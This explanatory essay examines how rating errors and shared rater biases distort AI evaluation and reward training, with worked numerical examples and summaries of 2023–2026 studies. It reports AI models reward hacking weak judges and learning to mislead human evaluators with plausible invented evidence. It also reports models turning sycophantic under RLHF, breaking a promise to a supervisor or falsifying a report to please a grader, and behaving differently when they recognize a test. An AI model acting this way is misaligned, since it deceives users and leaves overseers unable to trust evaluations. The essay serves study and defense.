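Some rating errors do far more damage than others. Random error varies from one rating to the next without a pattern. Severity lowers all of one rater's scores by a similar amount. With a shared error, all the raters misjudge the same kind of answer in the same way, such as by overrating answers with a confident tone.

### Effects on a ranking and on a reward

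In an invented example, raters grade two AI systems, Plain and Polished, on the same medical questions. Plain's answers deserve an average of 70 out of 100 and Polished's deserve 68, but Polished writes more smoothly.

| Error in the ratings | Plain's average | Polished's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 |
| Random error, averaged over many answers | about 70 | about 68 |
| The same harsh rater grades both systems | 65 | 63 |
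| A harsh rater grades only Plain | 65 | 68 |
| All raters add 5 points for smooth writing | 70 | 73 |

Rating more answers mostly solves the problem of random error. If a single rating is typically off by 20 points, the gap between the two averages is typically off by 4 points with 50 answers each, and the worse system comes out ahead about three times in ten. With 1,000 answers each, that happens about once in 80 times. Differences in raters' severity are harmless if the same raters grade both systems, but can reverse the ranking if they don't. Adding answers or raters doesn't remove the 5 points for smooth writing.

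These errors affect a reward in much the same way. When training favors answers that score above the average of several attempts, as Poutine's did, a judge that takes 5 points off every answer changes nothing, because the average falls by 5 points too. The exception is a judge so harsh that every answer fails and none scores above the others. Random error slows learning without pushing the model in any particular direction, but a judge that gives extra points for smooth writing pushes the model toward smooth writing at every step.

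*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error.

Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score by exploiting the judge's bias instead of improving quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a bias that shifts the score by the same amount throughout training cannot explain why quality falls while the score rises. When that happens, the model's answers must have changed in a way that the judge favors.

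### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Take a set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, on which two raters agree 75% of the time. If they err independently and each is right with probability p, the same reasoning as for HealthBench's physicians gives

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, and so p = 0.854.

A perfect model would therefore score only about 85% if one rater supplied the answer key. If the key is the majority verdict of three raters, it is right whenever at least two of them are, with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single rater is right. The perfect model would then score 94%, or almost 98% with five raters.

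An unreliable answer key also makes models look closer in accuracy than they are. Scored against one of these raters, a model that is right 95% of the time gets 82%, and one that is right 85% of the time gets 75%. The benchmark shows a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all raters give the same wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated textbook, and err independently on the rest. To agree 75% of the time overall, they must agree on 72% of the remaining questions. Each rater is then right about 83% of the time on those questions, but only 75% of the time overall.

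| | Score against one rater | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, independent errors | 85% | 94% |
| Perfect model, some shared errors | 75% | 83% |
| Model that has learned the shared errors and is otherwise perfect | 85% | 93% |

The model that repeats the textbook's mistakes scores ten points higher than the perfect one. Its score is almost exactly what a developer would expect from a perfect model if they assumed the raters' errors were independent. The raters agree 75% of the time whether or not their errors are independent, so the developer can't use the agreement rate to check that assumption.

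### Choosing the top-rated answer

Developers often have a model write many answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest rating, a method called best-of-N. The winner stands out partly by luck. If the ratings of 100 answers follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the winner's rating will be around 75, because the highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

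If the ratings have a reliability of .60, the same as the net reliability of California's ordinary road test, only 60% of the variation in ratings reflects quality. A winner rated 75 when the average is 50 then has an expected quality of 50 + 0.60 × 25, or 65. Choosing it is still much better than choosing at random, but on average 40% of its apparent advantage is rating error. The top system's score on a crowded leaderboard is inflated in the same way. A fresh set of ratings would give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality if the original errors were random.

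Averaging the ratings of several raters reduces random error. Four raters would raise the reliability to .86 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the winner's real gain would grow from 15 points to 18, compared with 19 for perfect ratings.

But if half of the error variance comes from a bias that all raters share, the real gain reaches only about 17 points, even with an unlimited number of raters. The shared bias also accounts for 5.6 points of the winner's rating, compared with 5.0 points with one rater, because removing the random error makes the choice depend more on both quality and the bias.

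Quality still improves in this example because the bias is unrelated to quality. If raters favor something that makes answers worse, such as padding, strong selection for high ratings can lower quality while ratings keep rising.

### Overoptimization

In the standard experiment on this problem, from 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized against a small model's scores and tracked the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score rose at first and then stalled or fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

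The 2023 study measured optimization by KL divergence (K), or how far the optimized model's choice of answers had moved from the original model's. The usual formula for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. The gold score initially rose in proportion to √K.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the limit depends on the number of comparisons used for training, M. They proved that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

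√(the smaller of K and ln M).

Pushing K far beyond ln M brings no further real gain, even if every label is correct. To test this, the researchers had a large reward model judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller models on those judgments, and used them to select answers to 128 new prompts. The highest gold score reached with any amount of selection closely followed the predicted curve. In its pure form, the law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits the data nearly as well and also implies steeply diminishing returns.

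The same pattern held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse. Reward models can evidently extract a useful signal from very unreliable comparisons. However, the noise in this experiment didn't push labels in any consistent direction, except toward uncertainty in close calls, so the result doesn't show what happens when all raters share a bias. The researchers could also see the gold score and stop at its peak, which a developer with only human ratings can't do.

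*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how easily developers could miss noisy labels. Wu trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for the better and worse answers. For a larger model, it took 33%. But accuracy, the usual check of how often a reward model picks the preferred answer, hardly changed. With 10% of the labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

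Wu then used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the choices were no better than random. But the scores the corrupted model gave its chosen answers kept rising as it chose from more answers. Its scores correlated with answer length at .39, compared with .16 for the model trained on the original labels, so it apparently relied on superficial features.

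The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact. This is a problem for expert ratings, because experts disagree most on borderline cases. More data may not dilute such errors. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), a reward model tends to memorize wrong labels on the kinds of answer where raters very often err.

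### How training amplifies a shared bias

Raters may share a bias toward answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what happens to this bias in training. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model that predicts human choices. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

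In the idealized form of RLHF that they analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β (beta) expresses how hard the training pushes. If agreeing and correcting answers have equally spread-out rewards that follow a bell curve, this means

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap),

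where the gap is how much more reward agreeing answers earn on average.

Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and the gap is 0.5. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time if β is 2 and 65% of the time if β is 4. A judge's severity doesn't change these rates because it lowers the reward for both kinds of answer equally. Random error doesn't change them either, as long as it affects both kinds alike. Only the shared bias does, and its effect on the odds of agreement grows exponentially with β.

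Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N increased, best-of-N sampling produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others, so optimization strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already scored higher.

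The experiment does not show that human raters caused the lean, because the reward models may also have failed to recognize which answers were correct. Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces random error, but it would not help with either cause.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Training models to get high ratings can make them less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, but on a shopping benchmark the answers contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading selections of true facts.

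In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used questions about long stories and programming problems, both with known solutions. The reward for story answers came from a model trained on human judgments, and the reward for programs came from passing the two simplest available software tests. They then recruited 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

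| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. The trained story model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on a few quick tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

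*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports a serious problem in the code behind these figures. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to give correct answers, so it can earn more reward only by sounding right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

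Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer language model but cut the stories short again, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

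The original study therefore gives a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it remains good evidence of what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the facts. Experts who rate work they can't fully verify are in a similar position.

### AI judges as the source of reward

A model trained with an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with either a weak or a strong AI judge applying the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies, which took no part in training, also graded the results. At intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three outside models rejected.

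| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. On the science questions, it wrongly passed 20% of criteria and wrongly failed 4%. Wrong passes are more dangerous for training because they reward a model for something it hasn't done. A common error of this kind was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

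Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers had kept out of training, confirmed the pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. The decline did not show in the weak judge's own scores, which were highest at or near the end of training.

Training with a better judge can still make a model's answers worse if the rubric is bad. AI judges preferred the model trained with the strong judge when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they judged overall quality without a rubric. Training had made answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

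*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to the scoring rule. Training on medical rubrics raised a model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

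The rubrics used a weighted sum, so the model could make up for missing the key decision by adding easy advice. The researchers regrouped the criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided certain failures, somewhat as a disqualifying error in a driving test overrides the driver's other marks. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, and the ordinary HealthBench score did not fall. But 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the scoring rule was only part of the problem. Training with the ordinary weighted sum did better in other areas, including creative and practical writing, where judges who saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model.

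### Models that side with the grader

A model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval in general, instead of any particular feature that earns it. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves as intended, and ordinary tests can't detect the difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, detected it by changing what models had learned about their grader and measuring how their behavior changed.

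The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They then trained copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on this information.

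In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

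The documents about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

To check whether later versions had simply learned the documents better, Højmark and colleagues ran similar comparisons with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and with different pairs of authorities. The grader's influence grew during training, but the results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. The method also usually gave the right answer for models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, although it was less successful with one trained to please users.

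Redwood Research, a safety research organization, trained two models on tasks where they could cheat, and these models also became more responsive to the grader. On one test of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. It does not show how the released o3 behaves, since that model had safety training. But it suggests why rating errors could matter more as models become more capable. A model that can work out what a grader will reward can find the grader's mistakes without trial and error.

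### When a model recognizes a test

Like learner drivers, AI models sometimes know when someone is testing them, so a test may show their best performance rather than their typical one. Højmark and colleagues put information about the grader into training documents partly because a model might recognize the same information in a prompt as a test, as happened in some of their examples. One model identified the stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

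The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such behavior occurs but not how often. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, which is stronger evidence that awareness of grading can affect what a model does, at least during training.

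A model that recognizes when it is being tested undermines the evaluation even if every rating is correct. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test. Raters would find nothing wrong with its test answers, and adding more raters would not help. To find the problem, the developer would need to sample ordinary conversations or make the test hard to distinguish from them.

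### What each remedy can repair

Using several raters per item reduces random error, and it also reduces the effect of individual raters' severity if the raters vary from item to item. It doesn't reduce bias that all the raters share. A varied panel, such as one whose members trained in different countries, can reveal some shared errors through disagreement.

Calibration sessions, in which raters score the same examples and discuss the differences, mainly reduce severity errors and misunderstandings of the rubric. At the evaluation organization Forum AI, Goldfarb and colleagues have experts complete exercises on ambiguous and already scored cases before joining a panel. If raters keep disagreeing about a standard, the researchers revise its wording. This can correct an unclear rubric, but raters, like driving examiners, can also come to agree on a mistake.

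Statistical models can correct for severity without retraining anyone. The many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers use for essays and oral exams, estimates separate numbers for the answer, the criterion and the rater. For yes-or-no ratings,

ln(odds of "met") = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater.

If an answer's quality exceeds a criterion's difficulty by 1, a rater with a severity of 0 marks the criterion as met 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 does so 50% of the time. The model estimates how severe each rater is and adjusts the scores accordingly. This requires raters to grade some of the same answers, or some assurance that they graded similar work. The method would suit the Californian examiners whose failure rates differed widely even though they each tested the next person in line. It would change little in HealthBench,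 where Borgohain and Mariathas found that leniency hardly mattered.

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdicts, estimates the raters' error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the results settle. If two raters who are right 70% of the time say yes and one who is right 95% of the time says no, the model puts the probability of yes at 22%, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

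This works well against careless raters. But the basic model assumes that raters err independently once the right answer is fixed, so it tends to treat a shared error as the right answer. If two raters have the same misconception and a third does not, the model may score the third as unreliable. HealthBench's usual two grades per case would also give the model little data.

Some systematic errors are easier to correct because they don't depend on what the answers say. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, training can treat errors as random even if they favor one position, such as the answer on the left. A preference for flattery is harder to correct because it depends on the content of the answer.

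Training on the full distribution of ratings fixes a different problem, false certainty. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the standard model of preferences implies a reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. A developer who keeps only the majority choice trains the reward model as if A always wins, and training then keeps widening the gap. Keeping the split should help most with close comparisons, where Wu found wrong labels especially harmful. It does not correct bias, because a biased panel produces a biased distribution.

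Asking raters to justify their choices is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed the rejected answer as their choice. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and their explanations for answers they had rejected were about as long as those for answers they had chosen.

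Developers can penalize a specific bias they know about. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps a trained model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes too. Developers can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues found that developers can judge when to stop by comparing the probabilities a model gives the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. This measure closely followed the outside panel's scores (correlations of .91 to .97), but it has been tried on only four training runs.

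Only a check against something other than the ratings can reveal an error that all raters share. For medical advice, that might mean following patients for months. Such checks also have to stay out of training to remain independent. Forum AI, for example, keeps its test questions secret so that companies can't optimize for them.

Wen and colleagues used such a check in their programming task. The reward depended on two simple software tests per problem, but the researchers judged whether a program was correct using the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. Without the full set, they would have seen only that people approved of more programs after training. When they used it as the reward, the programs became more accurate, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often. But a developer who did this would need new tests to find the mistakes that the full set missed.
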